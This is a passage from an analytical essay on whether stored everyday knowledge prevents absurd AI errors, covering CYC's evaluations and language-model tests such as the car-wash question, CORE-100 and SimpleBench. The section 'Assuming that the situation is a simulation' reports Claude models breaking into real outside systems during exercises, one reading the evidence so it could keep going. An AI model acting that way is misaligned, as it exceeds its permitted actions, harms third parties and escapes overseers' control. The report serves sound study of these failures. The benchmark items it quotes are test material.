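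The closest practical use to such a test is finding impossible entries in databases. *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996) lists database integration among CYC's pilot applications. In Lenat's payroll example, a date of birth and a date of hiring can each look valid, and the error can be detected only by knowing that small children do not have jobs. Hiltzik reported that even Vaughan Pratt, the Stanford critic who questioned CYC in 1994, was impressed by how it flagged inconsistencies between databases.

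This shows that a program can use everyday facts to catch obvious errors, but not that it needs CYC to do so. A payroll programmer can write the check on ages in one line. CYC would be worth its cost only if it caught many absurdities that no programmer had thought to check for, and Hiltzik gave no count of those.

The best-documented test of CYC was on chemistry. In 2002 Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, began Project Halo, which aimed eventually to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could tutor students and answer questions across the sciences. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* lists Noah Friedland as one of the project's first two leaders. The three teams in the pilot were Cycorp, the company Ontoprise, and a group led by the research institute SRI International, with help from Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin.

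Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. UT Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* explains that the organisers wanted to measure what such programs could already do, so they left little time for further research. They then locked the programs on identical servers and released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which tests first-year college chemistry. The teams translated the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that no translation gave away part of an answer. Three chemistry professors graded the answers and the explanations separately.

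| | SRI's team | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge at the start | A library of general concepts | None | About 14,000 concepts from CYC |
| Who encoded the chemistry | Engineers and four chemists | Engineers | Engineers |
| Multiple-choice score | About 70% | About 70% | Just over 50% |
| Overall place for correctness | First | Second | Third |
| Running time in the exam | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
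| Running time after later improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | About 27 hours |

The three programs scored fairly close together. Most graders gave them over 40 per cent for correctness, roughly a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, where the average human score was 2.82. This was a good result for all three, because Vulcan had privately set a standard so high that it expected the test to expose the technology's weaknesses.

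The result gave less support to the claim that CYC's common sense guards against errors. Ontoprise started from nothing, wrote 345 rules for answering questions, and finished slightly ahead of Cycorp's team, which could draw on CYC. Part of the gap came from the way Cycorp's program handled multiple-choice questions. When it could not prove one option right, it tried to prove the others wrong, and it sometimes returned several letters, which earned no marks. On the detailed calculations, where this did not matter, it did slightly better than the other two programs. But SRI's team was well ahead on the free-form questions, some of which called for a little common sense. The organisers had expected CYC's general knowledge to help there, and suspected that Cycorp's engineers had not managed to use it.

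Halo was not designed to test common sense, however. The organisers chose this part of chemistry because it was reasonably self-contained, so a base of everyday knowledge could contribute less. The teams also differed in other ways besides their starting knowledge, and the organisers thought SRI's chemists had helped a good deal.

After the exam, the organisers and teams looked for the cause of every lost mark. One recurring problem was that the engineers had encoded something incorrectly, overlooked an assumption of the field, or stated a rule at the wrong level of generality. Unstated assumptions therefore caused errors, as Lenat's thesis predicts, but many of these assumptions were ones that chemists take for granted and that no collection of everyday facts would include.

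One question came close to testing directly whether a program could notice an absurd answer. It asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the value was acceptable. The usual shortcut estimates the concentration of hydrogen ions by multiplying the acid's equilibrium constant by its concentration and taking the square root:

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

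This corresponds to a pH of about 7.4. Anything above 7 is alkaline, so the calculation implies that adding an acid made the water alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions from the water itself, and including them gives a pH just under 7.

All three programs failed this question badly. Besides storing the fact that acids have a pH below 7, a program had to compare its own result with that fact and work out what was wrong with its method. The organisers thought the programs failed because they could not reason about their own procedures. A person who gets 7.4 for an acid rechecks the calculation, and this habit is a large part of how people avoid obvious errors.

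### Whether a finite stock is enough

The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, provides the best evidence that CYC's knowledge was broad enough to be useful. From 2007 its researchers used CYC to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review gives "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" as a typical request (a pericardial window is an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). A doctor typed the request in a restricted form of English. CYC suggested pieces of a formal query, the doctor selected the right ones, and CYC assembled them, searched the records and displayed the reasoning behind each match.

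In a 2019 talk, Lenat reported that the work had required 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base. CYC already had 95 per cent of the assertions it used to answer the clinic's queries. This reuse is striking because most of the builders could not have had heart surgery in mind.

But Lenat was counting the assertions that CYC used, not the errors they prevented. Many may have been plain classifications, such as that an operation is an event, which the designer of an ordinary medical database would also have supplied. The doctors could also catch a misreading when they made their selections, before it did harm. And 120,000 new assertions for one area of medicine is a lot for a system that was supposed to supply the background in advance. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* estimated a cost of $5 per assertion for those years, so they would have cost about $600,000. The Halo teams'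 work cost $10,000 per page of the textbook, according to Semantic MediaWiki.

Davis and Marcus (2015) explained in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* why high reuse is also compatible with poor protection against absurd errors. In many subjects, a few cases are very common and a vast number are very rare. For example, anyone understands "moldy blueberry soda", but a Google search in June 2015 found no instance of it. Davis and Marcus conjectured that everyday knowledge follows the same pattern. A robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but few texts mention this and the robot will seldom need to know it.

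Progress would then slow at a mediocre level, as it does with a rule whose exceptions become rare only slowly. Lenat's 95 per cent gives the most weight to facts that many queries need, but the brittleness he set out to cure appears in unusual cases. The conjecture suggests that half a stock of common sense would provide much less than half the benefit. It does not rule out the safeguard, because a program could work out the rule about the cockroach from more general facts about dirt and drinks, as Davis and Marcus noted.

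### Whether the program finds the fact in time

The best-known evidence on this point is that Pratt suspected CYC contained facts it could not retrieve. He asked it whether people can run and how big the Earth is, with much the same result, and blamed the lack of any "mechanism for finding specific facts".

The session also tested much less than Pratt had planned, and a few questions put to one version of a program cannot establish an error rate. A reader summarised Pratt's written report in a 2001 reply to Hiltzik's article, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*. Pratt had brought a list of questions but barely started on it, and CYC seemed to cover less than a third of what Lenat's optimistic reports had led Pratt to expect. By 2001 the knowledge base was about three times as large as during the visit, but the reader doubted that this would have made a qualitative difference.

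In *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat distinguished the problem of whether a program can use its knowledge at all from the problem of whether it can do so quickly enough. He thought formal logic had solved the first, because it lets a machine derive the same conclusions that a person would draw from the same statements.

Making CYC fast took far more work. Cycorp's programmers wrote specialised inference modules, each of which handled one kind of problem quickly, such as working out that two classes share no members. CYC had two such modules in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. When one made progress, it posted the result in a shared workspace for the others to use. CYC fell back on a general theorem prover for problems that none of the modules could solve. By 2007 the programmers had noticed that CYC ran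 faster with the prover turned off, and in 2010 they turned it off permanently.

Relying on specialised modules was probably sensible, but if no module fits an unusual question, CYC can fail to use a relevant fact that it has stored. When CYC ran out of time on a problem, its builders would ask a human expert what shortcut people use and add it to the system. This fixed the kinds of failure they had already seen, much as engineers had always repaired expert systems.

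In the Halo tests of the early 2000s, the improved version of Cycorp's program took about 27 hours to answer 100 questions, or 16 minutes per question, while Ontoprise's took about five seconds per question. Sixteen minutes might be acceptable for checking a database overnight, but it is too slow for warning a doctor about a prescription. Stored facts could also go unused for reasons other than speed. The programs were also asked for the difference between the small 3 inside the formula HNO₃ and a large 3 in front of it. All three contained enough knowledge to work this out, but none had a method for comparing the two.

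### Whether new facts bring new errors

Almost nothing is publicly known about how often an addition to CYC made a previously correct answer wrong. Cycorp's staff checked by hand that each new assertion was correct by default, suitably general and in the best context. This probably kept out most false assertions. Davis presumed that nearly everything in CYC was true, apart from some assertions that might use the same symbol in slightly different senses.

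True assertions can combine to produce a false conclusion, as they did when CYC applied the rule about bronze to a statue. Checking the combinations by hand soon becomes impossible. A thousand assertions form about 500,000 pairs and two thousand form about two million, and many conclusions depend on more than two assertions. Contexts reduce the number of combinations, but they also separate some facts that belong together.

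The standard precaution against changes breaking existing answers is to keep a list of questions with known answers and rerun it after every change. SRI's team did this daily during Halo. Davis wanted Cycorp to publish how it kept new facts from breaking existing answers. He also wanted examples showing why CYC did not follow the wrong rule when several applied, because he thought choosing the right rule was probably harder than having enough rules. Without such evidence, CYC could have a high error rate that went unnoticed because the statements it stored were true.

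### The company's account and the outsiders'

Cycorp was proudest of its result in the Pentagon's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme. In July 1998 the evaluators gave CYC and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of difficult material to encode, then asked them complicated strategic questions. According to the company, CYC scored higher than all the others combined, and the Pentagon made it the core of its next programme.

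Hiltzik attributed this comparison to Cycorp and gave neither the scores nor the evaluators' judgement. CYC could have done very well, or the other systems could have done badly. If the twelve others averaged 4 points out of 100, for example, CYC would have needed only 49 to beat their total. The later contract suggests that the Pentagon was satisfied. But the test rewarded teams for encoding new material quickly, so even a decisive win would not show that CYC's everyday facts had prevented errors. The Halo team, which included people from Cycorp, later described the Pentagon's programmes as stepping stones towards rigorous evaluation.

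Davis and Marcus found no published systematic evaluation of CYC, though they knew that several organisations had carried out private ones. They could not tell how much of the knowledge base was common sense and how much was specialised material on subjects such as medical records or terrorism. Very few examples of CYC's everyday reasoning had been published.

CYC was hard to test partly because of secrecy, but also because, as Davis pointed out, there is no particular task on which to score it, as there is for a translation program. Checking a sample of its assertions would reveal little if nearly all are true, and measuring what is missing would require a list of everything that counts as common sense. He suggested using CYC to rule out impossible readings of a text, including nonsensical output from Google Translate. This would have tested the safeguard claim almost directly, and Davis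 thought success would be noteworthy even if the combined system did not beat the best translators.

Liu searched four decades of papers, talks and press reports for uses of CYC. The customers included banks, drug companies and intelligence agencies, and the products included a scanner for weaknesses in computer networks and an arithmetic game for schoolchildren. Liu found detailed accounts of only two applications, the one at the Cleveland Clinic and a database of more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks. Liu concluded that all the known commercial uses relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and found no evidence that CYC's broader intelligence gave it an advantage.

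A lack of published evidence is weaker than evidence of failure, because trade secrecy would hide successes as well. But Cycorp was selling common sense, so it had a strong reason to publicise a clear case in which common sense had prevented a costly mistake. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) still listed CYC's enormous store of knowledge first among the sources of its power.

Lenat's defence relied largely on how much knowledge customers reused and on Cycorp's survival. He said the company had been profitable from the beginning and had never taken on debt. Davis accepted that its customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for 30 years. But a well-made expert system could have satisfied them. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp's speaker described the company as "the last surviving large expert system company". This description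 supports Lenat's defence and Liu's criticism about equally.

Former employees, writing anonymously online, credited Cycorp with solving hard problems in large-scale inference and delivering projects that worked. But one also recalled programmers writing special-purpose algorithms to get a demonstration working by the next day, while Lenat believed that CYC had derived the answers from general principles. This person suspected that simpler software could have achieved a large part of the results, and wondered whether the last 10 per cent or so justified the extra complexity. Nobody can check these recollections, but they suggest that even people inside the company could not easily tell how much CYC's common sense contributed.

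### The comparison that would have settled it

A decisive test would have run the same application with and without the common sense. At the Cleveland Clinic, one version would have used all of CYC, and another would have used the 120,000 new assertions with only the older material they needed to work. Both would have answered the same queries from the same records, including some with deliberately planted errors, such as an operation dated after the patient's funeral. Judges who did not know which version had produced each answer would have counted the obvious errors, the false alarms and the answers that arrived too late.

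A fair test would also have needed a third version, in which engineers spent a comparable amount of money on extra medical rules and checks. Without it, a better result with CYC could have come merely from the extra work people had put in. The third version would have tested the former employee's suspicion that clients might do better with software built for their own field.

The test would have had to be fairly large, because obvious errors are rare in a program that is good enough to sell. If common sense cut them from 2 per cent of answers to 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They could use fewer if every version answered the same questions. Neither Pratt's few questions nor Halo's 100 would have been enough to detect an improvement of that size.

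Cycorp could easily have run such a test. Davis guessed that a thorough outside evaluation, though not this particular experiment, would take four or five experts several months each and someone at the company a couple of months. That is a tiny fraction of the 2,000 person-years spent on the knowledge base.

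## Obvious errors in systems that learned their background from text

The public can question language models, so outsiders have been able to run the kind of controlled test that Cycorp never published for CYC. Language models hold far more everyday knowledge than CYC did, though nobody entered it as assertions. If missing facts caused most of CYC's obvious errors, language models should seldom make similar ones.

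### The Winograd schema test

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and named it after Terry Winograd, who had published the first example. In a well-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big in one sentence and too small in the other. The program has to work out that "it" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so readers rely on knowing that a thing fits only inside something larger. A program that always picks the first noun gets one sentence of each pair right, which is no better than guessing at random.

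Lenat's argument about the box and the pen implies that word statistics could not settle such sentences, so people would have to enter the necessary knowledge by hand. Early results were consistent with this. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first program to do better than chance appeared only in 2018 and got 57.1 per cent of the original 285 examples right. A year later RoBERTa scored 90.1 per cent, about as well as people do.

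RoBERTa had learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text, and researchers had then trained it further on problems like the Winograd schemas. Nobody gave it a rule about containers. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accepted that the test was beaten. One of those colleagues, Gary Marcus, wrote with Lenat a year later about the faults of language models.

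The result is strong evidence against Lenat's view of word statistics, but the test was also easier than it looked. Take the sentence "The ambulance overtook the tractor because it was faster" and its twin, which ends in "slower". A program can get both right by associating ambulances with speed and tractors with slowness, without working out what happened on the road. Each question also identifies the one thing the program has to decide and offers two candidates. With an ordinary request, the program has to work out for itself which conditions the author left unstated.

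### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that the car wash was 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes how the question then spread to the forum Hacker News, where people connected it with the frame problem. McCarthy's qualification problem is probably a closer match, since the answers did not account for a condition that an action needs to succeed.

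Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasons, with no other instructions. On the first run only 11 chose driving. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times:

| Correct answers out of 10 | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models |
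| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

The usual reasons given in the wrong answers were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash would need the car, but still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the first run, arguing that producing the food to power a walk pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it gave much the same argument but recommended walking every time, so its one correct answer was not evidence that it had taken into account that the car had to be there.

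Wunderlich also arranged for 10,000 people to answer, and 71.5 per cent chose driving. That is surprisingly low, and it may reflect how people answer online surveys more than their common sense. The figure would be the same if 43 per cent of participants read the question and answered correctly while the other 57 per cent answered at random.

Small model size and a lack of extended reasoning seem to explain only some of the failures. In Wunderlich's tests, Grok-4-1 got eight out of ten with reasoning and none without. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, was right every time, and Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice. *BrainBench* (2026), which extends the car-wash question to a set of brainteasers, found that extended thinking brought only modest gains and worsened results in some categories.

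By late 2026 the car-wash question had become a poor test, because so many people had discussed it that newer models could have learned the answer from the web. SimpleBench is a better guide to the newest models. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with a catch. One question is how many whole ice cubes remain in a pan that is frying an egg. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives the results up to late 2025. The later figures come from a newsletter by Doroshenko and from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

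| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5 per cent in September. The human average, from only nine people, is 83.7 per cent, so the best models are now about level with ordinary adults on these questions. However, a model could do well on trick questions simply by treating every question as a possible trick.

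### Taking the requirement away

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model recommends driving to the car wash because the car has to be there or only because it has learned to recommend driving. In the test, someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. They don't need the car, so the right advice is to walk, but a model that has only learned to recommend driving will still tell them to drive.

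Their test, CORE-100, contains 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a few words at most. In one pair the object to transport is a couch or a lamp, and the change from couch to lamp reverses the sensible choice. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if the raters agreed and the edit reversed their preferred action. They then ran ten models in July 2026, seven times per version. If pA is how often a model chooses the cautious option when the hidden requirement applies, and pR how often it chooses that option when the requirement is gone, its selectivity is:

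S = pA − pR

A model that always takes the cautious option scores 100 per cent on an ordinary test but has a selectivity of zero. The table gives both rates and the selectivity, which is in percentage points and was calculated before rounding.

| Model | Cautious when required (pA) | Cautious when not required (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 84 |
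| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually kept applying one that was no longer there. An ordinary test would have ranked it first. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings were used to select the test scenarios.

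The best models seldom missed a requirement, and their misses were mostly of the car-wash type, in which some object has to be at the destination. The ten models together chose correctly 73 per cent of the time on this type, compared with at least 92 per cent on every other type. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

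A second experiment shows how the distance competes with the requirement. Li, Zhang and colleagues took seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a coffee shop, where the sensible answer really does depend on distance. For each distance d they measured a score s(d), the logarithm of the odds in favour of walking. A model that treated the car as indispensable would favour driving at every distance. In all seven models the car-wash scores instead followed roughly the same curve as the coffee-shop scores, shifted by a fixed amount δ:

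s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

GPT-OSS-120B correctly recommended driving to the car wash because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. It favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by only 0.9, and the shift for the car wash was about −2.5, which gives −1.6. If a model started at 6 for the coffee shop, the same shift would leave it at 3.5 and it would still recommend walking. The other six models all recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

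This resembles the numeric certainties that CYC's builders gave up, which could let one rule narrowly outweigh another for no good reason. If CYC had contained and retrieved the assertion that a car must be present to be washed, the distance would have made no difference.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

All of these models very likely had the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The most direct evidence that they sometimes fail to use such facts comes from changing the instructions while keeping the question the same. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with a short prompt that set out steps for working through a problem. The model recommended driving in all 100 trials. When the same steps were placed inside the much longer instructions of a commercial product, it recommended driving in none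 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. The model's stored knowledge was the same throughout, so a missing fact cannot explain the difference.

In the version with 6 correct answers, 7 of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but 5 of those 7 did not recommend driving. Four of the 6 correct replies recommended driving without mentioning this requirement.

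In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied such cases on a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out and padded them with numbers that invite a calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, refusing for the right reason 54.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and MiniMax-M2.7 only 8.8 per cent. These scores exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had got wrong.

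Many replies noted the problem and then supplied the plan anyway. Among replies that either did this or refused for the right reason, GLM-5.1 supplied the plan in 62 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 20 per cent. Wu and colleagues took such replies from four models and asked about the underlying fact again without the surrounding task, and the models now answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

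That is good evidence for those cases, but it covers only replies in which the model had already identified the problem. The researchers did not repeat the exercise for replies that carried out the task without objection, which made up 29 to 60 per cent of the four models' answers. Some of those replies may have come from real gaps in knowledge.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for knowledge of the hidden requirement inside two models whose internal workings can be inspected. They trained a simple classifier to detect whether the requirement applied, using the numbers each model computes between reading a prompt and answering it. The classifier was right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, but its results were only weakly related to the answers the models gave.

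They then gave each model a prompt that stated the requirement, copied the numbers the model computed at the end of that prompt, and inserted them while the model was processing the version that left the requirement unstated. In Qwen3-14B, the typical odds in favour of the right answer rose from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1, but in GPT-OSS-20B they hardly changed.

The title of their paper claims more than these experiments can establish. The two versions of a scenario describe different situations, so the classifier might be detecting the difference between a couch and a lamp rather than anything about what a person can carry. The inserted numbers came from a prompt that stated the requirement, so they could have supplied the missing fact instead of activating one the model already had. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is also ambiguous, because the researchers changed the numbers at only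 one stage of processing.

Together with the prompt experiments, though, the evidence suggests that language models make these errors mainly because they fail to use knowledge they already have. Vaughan Pratt suspected the same of CYC, but the mechanisms differ. CYC ran out of time searching its assertions, while a language model gives too much weight to a short distance. Adding the fact to either system's knowledge would not be enough to prevent the error.

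One possible remedy is to tell a model to look for unstated requirements. Wu and colleagues found that short instructions to check whether a task was feasible helped considerably, but every request in their test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 per cent. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three general instructions, such as listing the necessary conditions first, on four models and scored the models on both versions of each scenario. Only one of the 12 pairings of model and instruction reliably improved selectivity, by about 4 points. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent requirements 31 points more often.

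### Summaries that claim too much

Language models also overgeneralise, and the clearest evidence comes from their summaries of research. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 62 men under 40, and a summary reports that the drug lowers blood pressure. The summary extends the result to women and older men, whom the trial did not test. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the texts supported, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

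People also drop qualifications when they summarise research, but Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20 per cent of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 55 per cent of the models' summaries would have done so, which is less than three times the human rate.

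CYC's conclusion about Lenat's friends is the same kind of error, but CYC apparently had no description of its sample, whereas the models were given one and left it out. Adding a fact about the dangers of small samples would probably not have helped, since any of these models could explain those dangers if asked. They may have picked up the habit from their training text, because people often report a finding without saying whom it applies to.

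Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, the opposite of the trend on SimpleBench. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so their rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the finding does suggest that models can improve on trick questions without improving on summaries. An overgeneralised summary such as "the drug lowers blood pressure" sounds reasonable to readers, unlike the absurd wrong answer to a trick question.

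### Assuming that the situation is a simulation

Models that take actions, instead of only answering questions, can do damage if they make false assumptions about their environment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet.

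The instructions set up something like one of CYC's contexts, in which a single assumption made every action harmless. McCarthy had wanted programs to step outside a context and drop its assumptions, and these models had plenty of reason to do so. The most worrying of them, Claude Mythos 5, came across clear signs that its surroundings were real but kept describing them as simulated. Another model tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real, and at first concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns from points in the same record it carried on.

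Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched that of the fictional target. This assumption would have been correct if the exercise had been properly sealed. The people who set up the exercise had not foreseen a case where that condition failed, as the condition behind CYC's rule about bronze had also failed.

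A lack of information does not fully explain these errors. Anthropic said in July that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, but withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding events, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, the model admitted more readily that it might cause harm but went on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and that it was reckless about the consequences. If that is right, knowing more about what simulations look like would have helped little.

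Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training, and found no others as severe. In a simulated rerun of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

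### Checking a model against a knowledge base

Lenat and Marcus proposed in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* to combine language models with a system like CYC. The model would contribute its fluency and breadth, and the inference engine would contribute conclusions that a user can audit, because it can display each step of an argument and where each assertion came from. An invented example shows how the engine might check the advice to walk to the car wash:

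1. Washing a car at a place requires the car to be at that place.
2. The user wants to wash the car at the car wash.
3. The car is at the user's home.
4. Someone who walks somewhere leaves their car where it is.
5. If the user walks, the car will still be at home (from 3 and 4).
6. Nothing is in two places at once, so the car will not be at the car wash (from 5).
7. The user will not be able to wash it there (from 1, 2 and 6).

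The engine would reject the advice whatever the distance to the car wash, which the language models failed to do. But the user never stated premise 3, so the engine needs a default rule about where people's cars usually are. Something must also translate the question and the advice into formal statements, and a language model is the natural choice. That model could repeat the original mistake. If it recorded only that the user wants to get to the car wash, the engine would accept the advice to walk.

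Lenat and Marcus proposed a plan but did not report a trial of it, and outsiders would have had trouble running one. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts much of their diagnosis but describes CYC as proprietary and complex, and attributes its lukewarm reception outside Cycorp to its closed nature. The paper proposes replacing CYC with a simpler reasoning program, s(CASP), and illustrates this with applications such as a chatbot. These applications show that the parts can work together, but not how many obvious errors the reasoning program removes or how much good advice it rejects.

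An experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of that second risk, although the checker was a language model, not a knowledge base. They asked GPT-5.4 to grade 480 replies from CORE-100 whose correct grades they already knew. Given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 480 correctly. In a second round, it also received the hidden requirement for each scenario, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle, and a note of which answer was the tempting shortcut. It then marked wrong 95 of the 96 correct replies to questions from which the requirement had been removed.

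The requirement was true of the original scenario, but the grader applied it to a case where it no longer mattered. A formal checker with premise 1 would avoid this mistake, because the premise applies only to washing a car, not to gift cards. It would make the same mistake if a builder had entered the looser rule that people who go to a car wash need their car, which is true of nearly all of them.
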